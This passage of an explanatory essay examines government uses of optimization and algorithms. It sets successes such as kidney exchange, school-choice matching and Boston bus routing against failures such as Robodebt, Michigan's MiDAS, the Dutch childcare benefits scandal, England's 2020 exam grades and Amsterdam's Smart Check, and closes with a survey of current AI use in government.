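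| Plan | Round-the-clock positions saved | Fire protection lost, in companies |
|---|---|---|
| Close Engine 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Pair two medical units with fire companies | 4 | 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 |
| Pair all four | 8 | 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 |

Pairing all four units would save twice as much as closing Engine 9 and reduce protection by 60 percent as much. The original question was which company to close, so no amount of computing on it would have produced this answer.

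Firefighters improved the plan further. Geyer added a third firefighter to each pair so that the company could still go to a fire while its technicians were away. William Seward, a lieutenant in the training division, suggested equipping two engine companies on the outskirts for medical calls. The version that began in September 1991 had three pairs and Seward's two engines. The consultants' model predicted that the average trip to the most urgent medical calls would fall from 2.96 minutes to 2.66, and by about two minutes in five outlying districts. Medical calls were a better place to save time than fires. In 1990, three people died in fires, while the city had 571 cardiac calls and almost 100 other cases in which the patient was dead when the medical unit arrived.

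Swersey and colleagues compared the prediction for the outlying districts with real trips before and after the change and found close agreement. The city's controller put first-year savings at $1,420,706. However, Geyer was one of the paper's three authors, and the paper reports results in minutes and dollars, not lives saved.

The paper also appeared too early to report what became of the plan. The New Haven Independent reported in 2018 that the city had dropped it after about a year. Swersey says this happened because Rae left his job and his successor was more sympathetic to the firefighters' union, which wanted the positions back. The union's president said that the plan had failed "on all levels" and had put firefighters and residents at risk by sending out short-handed crews. Both men have reputations at stake, and no evaluation exists that could settle the disagreement. Swersey's account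 does fit a warning in *Implementation*, a textbook chapter on urban models, that an agency may stop using a model when its only advocate there leaves.

The idea has lasted elsewhere. St. Paul, Minnesota, already ran a similar system in 1991. INFORMS's *Emergency Personnel Trained in Fire and EMS can Increase Response Efficiency* (2023) summarizes a study from that year in which Swersey and Cheng Hua estimated that separate fire and medical crews would need 33 percent more people to respond as quickly, at an extra cost of more than $3 million a year. The estimate comes from a model, and Swersey had proposed the New Haven plan, but decades of daily use are good evidence that such a system can work.

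### Kidneys and school places

Many people with failing kidneys have a relative who would donate a kidney but whose blood or tissue type doesn't match. Two such patient-donor pairs can sometimes trade, with each donor giving to the other's patient. Suppose that pair A could trade with B, B with C, and C with D. If a hospital arranges the trade between B and C first, it will save two patients, but A and D will have no one to trade with. A computer that compares all the possible combinations will match A with B and C with D, and save all four.

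Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver worked out the theory in *Kidney Exchange* (2004) and helped surgeons in New England set up an exchange program. American exchanges now account for more than 1,000 transplants a year. Hospitals have to report every transplant to a national registry, so the evidence doesn't depend on the designers' own claims.

The early programs still maximized a proxy, the number of planned transplants. John Dickerson, Ariel Procaccia and Tuomas Sandholm showed in *Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange* that most planned matches never reached surgery, often because a last blood test revealed a problem. If each transplant has a 50 percent chance of going ahead and one failure cancels the whole trade, a three-way trade yields 3 × 0.5³ = 0.375 transplants on average, while a two-way trade yields 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. A program that counts planned transplants would therefore choose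 the three-way trade, even though the two-way trade yields more transplants on average. The programmers could correct this because they found out within weeks which plans had failed.

Hospitals also respond strategically. They can arrange the easy trades among their own patients and send only the hard cases to a national exchange. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues estimated in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019) that fixing this and related problems would increase exchange transplants by 30 to 63 percent. Kidney exchange therefore falls well short of its optimum, but patients are still much better off than they would be without it.

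School-choice matching began with a strategic problem. Boston used to offer places at each school first to the children who had ranked it as their top choice. A child who didn't get into a popular first choice might find the second choice already full, so some parents met to share tactics for filling in the form, and they gained at the expense of parents who didn't know the tactics. *The Boston Public School Match* (2005), by Roth, Sönmez, Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Parag Pathak, found that about a fifth of the students had listed oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and that more than a quarter of those students were not assigned to any school.

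The city adopted a different procedure, called deferred acceptance, in 2005. Each child applies to the first school on his list, and each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected children apply to their next choice, and a full school drops a child it is holding if one with higher priority applies. Placements become final when no more children apply. A child rejected by his first choice therefore has the same chance at his second as if he had ranked it first, so parents have no reason to misstate their preferences.

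New York had introduced a version for its high schools two years earlier. The number of students assigned to a school they hadn't listed fell from about 30,000 to about 3,000 in the first year. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Agarwal later found that the students most likely to have received such an assignment under the old system gained the most. They estimated how much students valued each school from the students' own rankings, so their results measure satisfied preferences more directly than education. The algorithm can stop the city from wasting places at good schools, though it can't add more. Its assignments take effect with very little human discretion, which makes school matching one of the most fully delegated systems in this history.

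### Cash for the poorest in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to send emergency cash to poor people during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it had no register of them. It worked with researchers and the charity GiveDirectly. They surveyed several thousand phone users about their living standards and trained a machine-learning model to identify patterns of phone use associated with poverty. The model estimated consumption for subscribers in the country's 100 poorest cantons, and people who registered and whose estimated consumption was below a cutoff received money through their phones.

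In *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (2022), Emily Aiken and colleagues tested the method against surveys. It wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than choosing whole areas, the alternative available to the government, but 9 to 35 percent more than methods that would have needed a complete social registry. Roughly half of the poorest people still missed out. The method was the best option available quickly, and the researchers who reported these results had also helped to build it.

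In a later experiment by the same group, a lottery determined which eligible people received their payments earlier. Surveys showed that the money had improved recipients' food security and mental health, but the phone data showed no such improvement. Phone use was a good enough proxy to help find poor people, but it could not show whether the aid had helped them. An AI agent that used phone data both to choose recipients and to judge the program would have concluded that the cash had no effect.

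People were unlikely to change their phone habits to qualify for payments in the first round, because nobody knew in advance that those habits would matter. They would have more reason to do so if the payments became permanent and the rule became known.

### Boston's buses and Boston's bells

Boston is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same MIT team optimized two things for its school district in the same year. The city adopted one and withdrew the other.

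The district had tried computerized bus routing before, in the fall of 2011, and nearly 40 percent of students arrived late in the first weeks, according to the Dorchester Reporter (2012). When the district held a contest for a better method in 2017, the drivers' union predicted another wave of late arrivals, as WBUR's *On Day 1, Boston School Buses Falter* (2017) recounts. The winning algorithm assigned students to stops, joined the stops into routes and matched buses to the routes. The ten employees who had previously spent thousands of hours on routing stayed on to adjust the computer's routes, partly because ordinary mapping software doesn't account for the fact that a 70-passenger bus can't easily make a U-turn, as Route Fifty (2019) explains.

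The district cut its fleet by 7 percent that summer and was still using the algorithm a year later, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, which district staff helped write. The team put the savings at $5 million a year, with no loss of service.

School start times are part of the same problem, because a bus that finishes one school's run by 7:30 can serve a second by 8:30 and a third by 9:30. If every school opened at 8:30, the district would need far more buses. The team's second algorithm searched for start times that would let teenagers sleep later, get young children home earlier, protect medically fragile students and keep costs down. In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy with those aims.

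When the district published the times, many families of young children learned that school would start two hours earlier. GBH (2017) reported that officials needed the earlier elementary hours to control transportation costs, and that parents thought this shifted the expense to them, because they would have to pay for longer after-school care. The Boston NAACP objected that the changes would fall hardest on families of color. Parents at the Henderson School asked WBUR (2017) why it would open so much earlier when the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile or autistic students. Within weeks the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the schedule. He maintained in a letter, reprinted in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the schedule would have met the district's academic goal, but he conceded "a more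 significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

The team omitted disruption as an outcome, or at least underweighted it. They could have added a penalty for every minute a school's hours moved. The city had to decide how large that penalty should be, and parents answered that question only after they saw specific times for specific schools. The committee had voted unanimously for a list of aims, but it is much easier to agree on aims than on who should give something up for them.

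The old schedule also hurt some families and schools, so the protest did not prove that the plan was worse. The teachers' union, which welcomed the withdrawal, acknowledged that it was bad news for families who wanted high schools to start later and for schools whose day ran from 9:30 until after 4:10. Those people had been putting up with the old hours for years and were less likely to protest.

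San Francisco later made a similar change and kept it. *Later school start times need not blow up transportation budgets* (Delarue et al., 2026) reports that optimization helped the city's schools adopt later start times and cut bus costs. Delarue was on the MIT team, so this account also comes from the designers. California had already passed a law requiring later starts at most high schools, which settled part of the argument before the modeling began.

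Good routes have not made Boston's buses reliable for everyone. The City of Boston reported that 94 percent of morning trips were on time in March 2025, and credited new contracts, better staffing and modernized routing. The following school year, one bus to the Curley K-8 School was late more than 150 times, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *LATE BUSES, LOST TIME* (2026). Its riders lost up to 1,933 minutes of class, about a week of school, but delays on one bus would hardly change a citywide average.

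### Conditions for success

Five conditions seem to separate the successes from the failures: people agree on the goal, the proxy is close to the outcome, results come quickly and visibly, people have little room to respond strategically, and the losers can object. These conditions are hypotheses, because they come from a handful of cases whose results were already known. The ratings below are judgments, and a reader could reasonably change several.

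| Case | Agreed goal | Close proxy | Quick, visible results | Little room for strategy | Losers can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Haven | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kidney exchange | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| School choice | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Togo | Yes | Partly | No | At first | Hardly |
| Boston bus routes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boston start times | No | No | Never tried | Yes | Yes |

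Only the bus routes meet all five conditions, so any condition that another success lacks can't be strictly necessary. Togo's program did well even though people had little chance to object, since a person turned down because of her call records could hardly check the calculation. Kidney exchange works even though hospitals game it a good deal.

Whether a plan lasts may depend most on agreement about its goal. The two plans without that agreement were the start times, which never took effect, and the New Haven reorganization, which lasted about a year. The union in New Haven held that no increase in fire risk was acceptable, however much time the plan saved in medical response.

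The effect of giving people a chance to object is harder to judge. In New Haven, the chief's objections improved the plan, but the union's helped end it. Objections also have to be able to change the decision. Firefighters and residents in New York challenged the closings in court but did not stop them. Parents in Boston had a published list of times nine months before any bus would run on them, when the superintendent could still change his mind.

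## Did later government algorithms fail in the same ways?

Unlike Boston's parents, some people on welfare have learned of a computer's decision only after it took effect, when a debt collector called. Several such systems have become notorious since about 2010. These cases can show whether the old causes of failure have recurred, but not how often government algorithms go wrong.

### Averaged income in Australia and Michigan

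Australia pays benefits by the fortnight, and people who earn more in a given fortnight receive less. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover money from people it thought it had overpaid. The tax office could give it a person's earnings for the year, but not for each fortnight. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the discrepancy, and demanded repayment if they didn't disprove it.

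Under a hypothetical benefit rule, a student is entitled to $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She studies for half the year and earns nothing, then stops claiming and works for the other half at $2,000 a fortnight. She was entitled to the full $500 while she studied. Robodebt's error was to average annual income across fortnights, which would make it appear that she earned $1,000 a fortnight while claiming and was entitled to only $50.

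| | What happened | With averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

A 10 percent penalty would bring the bill to $6,435, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing. Students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years don't coincide, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by the expert who studied averaging for the later public inquiry.

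The department already knew how to avoid this error. *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023), a reprint of the inquiry's overview, describes the earlier practice. Each year staff took the 20,000 or so most suspicious cases, read the files, contacted each person and, if necessary, asked employers when they had paid the person. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three years, and by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week. The government expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

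In the pilots only about 40 percent of people had made contact. Many had moved since claiming benefits, and some could no longer get payslips from jobs they had left years before. The department treated a failure to respond as grounds for a debt. By late January 2017 it had used averages to bill 99,404 people, 76 percent of those the online system had processed.

Averaged income was a poor proxy for fortnightly income, but a better model would not necessarily have saved the scheme. An AI agent might well have spotted the flaw, but the department's lawyers had already warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that another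 had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated complaints in 2017 and then declared the debts accurate. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled against averaging several times. The department corrected those individual debts and carried on, which was easier because nobody published the rulings.

The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averages could not prove a debt. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that about 433,000 people received illegitimate debts. Many later reopened their class action because new evidence had persuaded the applicants that the original settlement was unfair, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025).

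On June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments based on individual assessments should begin in mid-2028, more than thirteen years after the lawyers' first warning. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above what the whole package was supposed to save.

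Michigan had made much the same mistake. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched for fraud by comparing claims with employers' records. It sometimes spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, so someone who lost a job halfway through a quarter could appear to have worked while on benefits. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking, and treated not replying within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, plus interest.

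The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made from October 2013 to August 2015. It had to reverse about 85 percent of the 40,195 made by software alone, and about 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. The staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much they helped. But the 44 percent reversal rate suggests that staff involvement was a weak safeguard when staff began with the computer's accusation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people.

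Michigan ended the fully automatic findings in 2015. In July 2022 its Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that victims could sue the state for damages, and that October, seven years into the case, the state agreed to pay $20 million. As in Australia, the agency had made people prove they had done nothing wrong, so a guess about someone's weekly income became a debt unless the person fought it.

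### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to decide which childcare benefit claims its staff should examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), lacking Dutch nationality raised a person's risk score, and the officials who received high-scoring files could not see the reasons for the scores. The authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants.

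The risk score influenced whom officials suspected, but much of the damage came from how much they then made parents repay. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and for years the authority and the courts read the law as requiring those who could not prove they had paid their full share to return the whole benefit. In a hypothetical case, a family has a bill of €10,000, the state pays €9,000, and the family can prove that it paid only €800 of its €1,000 share. Under a proportional rule, the benefit would be 90 percent of the €9,800 in proven payments, or €8,820, so the family would repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it would repay €9,000. A more accurate model would still have left families like this one with ruinous debts, and a model without bias would have spread those debts more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents.

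Fraud teams also acted without the algorithm, stopping payments to groups of parents who used the same childminding agency on the theory that most were probably guilty. A parliamentary inquiry, in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the administrative courts, the highest of which had dropped the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites the scandal as an example of what happens when people can't effectively contest a decision.

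### Medical costs and exam grades

The clearest case of a misleading proxy comes from American health care, though the system was a commercial product, not a government program. Hospitals and insurers used it to find patients who would benefit from extra attention, such as regular calls from a nurse. The software ranked patients by the likely cost of their care in the coming year, on the assumption that expensive patients are the sickest.

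In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan tested the algorithm on about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Among patients who scored just high enough to qualify automatically for the program, Black patients therefore had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Selecting patients by illness instead of predicted cost would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

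Better predictions of cost would have left this bias in place. Rivlin's department had a similar problem in the 1960s, when its benefit-cost ratios gave less weight to low-paid people because they had less income to lose. The hospital software was much easier to correct than Robodebt, though. Obermeyer and his colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent. A more capable analyst could remove this fault, but only after someone asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

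England's 2020 exam grades also came from a model that met its target. When the pandemic forced the government to cancel exams, ministers told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep results broadly in line with earlier years. Teachers gave each student a predicted grade and ranked the students in each subject. Except in small classes, Ofqual then ignored the predicted grades. It used the school's results from the previous three years and its current students' earlier exam results to work out how many of each grade the school should receive, then distributed the grades in order of rank. If a class received four A grades, the student ranked fifth got a B, however good she was. An excellent student at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade had little chance of getting one.

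On August 13 students received their A-level results, which decide university places. The model had lowered about 39 percent of teachers' grades. Students in small classes were more likely to keep their teachers' grades, and private schools had more small classes. The share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools but by only 2 points in comprehensive schools. Students protested, and on August 17 the government let everyone have the teacher's grade if it was higher.

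Ofqual had largely achieved the stability that ministers wanted. Its model gave A or A* to 27.6 percent of entries, compared with 25.2 percent the year before. The reversal raised the figure to about 38 percent. The teachers had clearly been generous, so their grades weren't accurate either. But people wanted a grade to reflect a particular student's work, and the model was built to reproduce a school's usual pattern of results. Better software could have improved the estimates, but it could not have established how a student would have done in an exam she never took.

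| Case | Proxy or rule | Time until officials stopped it | Main cause of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Annual income spread over fortnights | Over four years | Savings target, unlawful rule and reversed burden of proof |
| MiDAS | Averaged wages and unanswered questionnaires | Almost two years | Reversed burden of proof |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Risk score, then full repayment for small shortfalls | About six years | Harsh rule, applied unequally |
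| American health software | Future cost in place of illness | Unknown | Outcome omitted |
| England's exam grades | A school's past results | Four days | Outcome omitted |

Gaming, the main subject of Campbell's law, played little part in these failures. The people being judged had hardly any chance to manipulate the systems, and in Australia the serious deception came from officials.

The differences in timing probably have more to do with the victims than with the software. English students all received their results on the same morning, knew what they had lost, and had parents and teachers who would complain with them. Robodebt's notices went to people separately, at home, and did not explain the calculation. Even after newspapers had widely reported false debts, the government kept the scheme for almost three more years and attacked its critics.

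### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Amsterdam began designing a welfare algorithm called Smart Check in 2019, knowing how badly other such algorithms had gone wrong. Caseworkers were referring suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes, and more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find wrongdoing in a higher proportion of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

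The designers took most of the precautions that experts recommend. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, and left out gender, age, nationality and postal code. Data-protection officials and the consulting firm Deloitte approved it, but a council of welfare recipients and advocates did not. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop the experiment, because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and it thought the intrusion was disproportionate, but the city continued.

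Smart Check's proxy was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which it learned from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that this label was partly subjective. The training data also looked unlike the work ahead: more than half of those cases had the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data. The original model produced these results, in which "blameless" means that an application did not warrant investigation:

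| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, as a share of blameless applicants | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Blameless, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged foreigners by the first three measures and Dutch people by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. The city chose to equalize the second measure across groups so that they would share the burden of needless investigations.

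It could not have equalized everything. If *p* is the share of a group whose applications warrant investigation, *d* the share of its flagged applicants who are blameless, and *t* the share of its investigation-worthy applicants whom the model catches, then

share of blameless applicants flagged = p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × t

The table implies that *p* was about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants. Even if *d* and *t* had been the same for both groups, the model would have flagged blameless non-Dutch applicants about 1.7 times as often as blameless Dutch ones. A more accurate model can't remove that conflict unless its predictions are perfect, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters. *p* also came from the judgments of city staff, who may have been biased.

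The designers changed how much different cases counted in the training data, and the gap between Dutch and foreign applicants nearly disappeared. The gap grew for full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, so in 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It now wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than foreigners, and women 22 percent more often than men. Both biases were the reverse of the original ones. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €535,000.

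Lighthouse thinks that the city could easily have reduced the number of investigations by raising the score needed for a flag, but that the new bias was harder to explain. Some of that bias may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 108 of the men and 132 of the women, or 22 percent more women than men. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance nearly one time in ten. Checking smaller groups, such as foreign mothers, would require far more applicants, and each could face an investigation while the city collected the data. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

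Amsterdam's care protected people because the city measured the results and quit within months, whereas Michigan and Australia had carried on despite far worse errors. But even with that care, the city did not produce a system that beat the caseworkers. The hardest problems were a doubtful label and a disagreement about what fairness required, and neither came from carelessness by the designers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed the project, asked why it didn't look instead for people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. A mistake in that search would usually result in an unnecessary letter, while a mistake by Smart Check could send an investigator to an innocent person's home.

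### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues argue that "predictive optimization" is flawed as a category. They use the term for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. Among the cases above, the health software fits this definition best. Robodebt and MiDAS largely applied fixed rules, and Smart Check learned from officials' past judgments. The worst scandals are therefore poor evidence for this argument, which needs support from other cases.

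Their central objection is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that two students will drop out, but extra tutoring will help only the one who is struggling, not the one who is moving to another city. One algorithm learned that pneumonia patients with asthma did unusually well, because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care. Using that prediction to send them home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. Predictions can also change what they predict, as when a high risk score leads to higher bail, which makes another crime more likely.

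They add six more objections, some of which apply equally to the evaluations and fire models of the 1970s. Proxies differ from the outcomes people care about, training data differ from the population a tool is used on, and people change their behavior to score well. Many social outcomes are hard to predict. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and claimed it would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76 to 83 percent of the time. Outside researchers found a rate of 63 percent, when guessing would give 50. Error rates also differ between groups, as Amsterdam found.

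The remaining objection is cost, because an agency that has to explain each decision and let people challenge it needs the staff that automation was supposed to replace. In Robodebt, for example, the department had to bring in many temporary workers to answer questions when the online system failed.

Wang and colleagues examined eight widely used systems, including tools for setting bail, screening reports of child abuse and hiring, and concluded that all seven objections applied to all eight. For 34 of the 56 combinations of system and objection, they had only partial or circumstantial evidence, which they blame partly on companies' secrecy. They chose the eight systems for importance, so their results can't show how many systems do more harm than good. They conclude that governments should presume such systems illegitimate until developers answer the objections, but they don't call for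 banning all of them.

The main reply is that an algorithm should be compared with whoever would otherwise decide. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues, examined bail decisions in New York City, where judges are supposed to consider whether a defendant will return to court. It estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing missed dates. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done, so the estimate relies on comparing strict judges with lenient ones. It also assumes that officials would follow the algorithm. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consider a risk score in 2011. The judges released slightly more people at first, then drifted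 back toward their old habits, and the promised gains did not appear.

A randomized trial offers better support for algorithms. In *Better Together?* (2025), Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills gave child-protection workers access to a risk score for some reports of possible abuse but not others. Children in the cases with a score later went to the hospital with injuries less often. This is close to the evidence that Wang and colleagues say developers should provide, because it measures the effect on children's safety instead of the accuracy of a forecast. Staff used the score as advice, so the trial would not justify basing decisions on the score alone.

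Mullainathan has also argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. The health software supports the claim, since its makers could test a new version on old records. Smart Check supports it less well, because its bias returned in a different form. But building Smart Check led Amsterdam to check its caseworkers for bias, and the city found that they had wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. The city later dropped the algorithm and went back to those caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, according to the Pulitzer Center, has postponed it several times.

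## How much policy do governments now let AI choose?

Robodebt, MiDAS and Smart Check helped decide whom to bill or investigate under existing welfare policies, but not how much welfare to pay or who should qualify. Under full policy optimization, an AI agent would make those larger choices and revise them as results came in. As of the end of 2026, no government is publicly known to let AI do this for any major social policy. Governments use AI a lot, but mostly for paperwork and advice.

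| What the AI does | Examples | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and summarizes | Letters, case files, transcripts of hearings | Very common |
| Recommends | Fraud-risk scores, lists of contracts to cancel | Common |
| Decides individual cases | Fees and payments, mostly by fixed rules | Uncommon for systems that learn |
| Chooses policy settings | Highway tolls that vary with traffic | Rare and narrow |

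The last row covers only narrow decisions, such as setting tolls. On Interstate 66 near Washington, D.C., Virginia uses software that can change the toll every six minutes to keep traffic moving at an average of at least 55 miles an hour. State officials chose that goal, and drivers see the result at once. The software is also far simpler than an AI agent.

### Mostly paperwork

The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reviews 200 uses of AI in 11 functions of government. Most served the public directly or helped with internal operations. Fewer supported policymaking, and only a handful evaluated policies. The 200 cases were not a representative sample, but French state inspectors reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. Their report, *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), compares 13 countries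 besides France and finds that they usually used AI to draft text, search regulations, summarize documents, and sort and handle cases. It also reports 141 AI products in France's central government. AI agents were only starting to appear, in countries such as Estonia and South Korea, and worked under human supervision.

These modest uses can be valuable. At one French service, staff who used AI to search documents cut the average time to answer the public from 19 days to three.

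The British government's register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, includes a chatbot that explains security policies to tax officials and a service that suggests wording for inspection reports on children's homes. A few tools more closely resemble those behind the scandals of the 2010s, such as one that assesses the risk of fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The total number of tools in use is unknown. In Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), a record of written answers to Parliament, a minister concedes that no single reporting system counts them all.

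The United States publishes a much larger inventory, with 3,611 uses for 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the previous year's total as 1,757, an increase of 105 percent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69 percent, which implies an earlier total of more than 2,100. Some of the growth comes only from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60 percent were at or before the pilot stage.

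The inventory is also incomplete. It excludes the Defense Department and much of the intelligence community, and Brookings notes that it doesn't cover AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report ordinary commercial software in bulk. Some officials also use chatbots without telling anyone. In a 2025 survey that Cunéo and colleagues cite, 40 percent of French local government staff used AI tools without permission. If an official asks a chatbot which of two policies is better and recommends its choice as her own, no inventory will record the chatbot's role.

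### When advice works like a decision

American agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" uses of AI, in which the AI's output is "the principal basis" for a decision. They reported 445 such uses for 2025. They decided that another 110 uses, which the rules presume to be high-impact, were not, often on the grounds that the AI's output was not the principal basis. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all.

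Suppose a caseworker agrees with a risk score in 98 of 100 cases, but would have decided 30 of the 100 differently without it. Officially, she made all 100 decisions and the score was only advice. Her files wouldn't show that it changed 30 of them. To find that out, the agency would have to withhold the score in some cases and compare the results, as researchers did in the child-protection trial.

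Few agencies seem close to that standard. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required risk information, such as how the agency had tested the system or how people could appeal.

Staff cuts may also lead governments to delegate decisions to AI tools that previously only advised them. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the Department of Agriculture, said that his department no longer had the people to supervise every AI task, so the tools would have to do the work "and then report back to us." He wanted agents to have minimal privileges and staff to monitor the networks continuously. He was talking more about computer systems than farm subsidies, but an office that processes subsidies can also run short of staff.

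Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, has started an experiment that comes closer to delegation. Since January 2026, private companies in six states have used AI to help review requests for certain treatments before Medicare agrees to pay. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. But the companies earn a share of the money saved when patients don't receive care judged wasteful, adjusted for quality. That gives them a reason to be strict, much as the Texarkana contractor had a reason to teach the test. The clinician who is supposed to correct for this works within the same arrangement.

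### Contracts and regulations marked for cutting

DOGE used AI to recommend cuts on a large scale. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) describes a program that a DOGE engineer, Sahil Lavingia, wrote soon after he arrived at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The program used a language model to label more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them. It gave the model only the first few pages of each contract. The model also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth about $35,000.

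Lavingia said that nobody should simply run his code and do what it recommended. By the time ProPublica published its investigation, the department had canceled at least two dozen of the marked contracts, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Staff had reviewed the list, so it is unclear how many of those contracts would have survived without the program.

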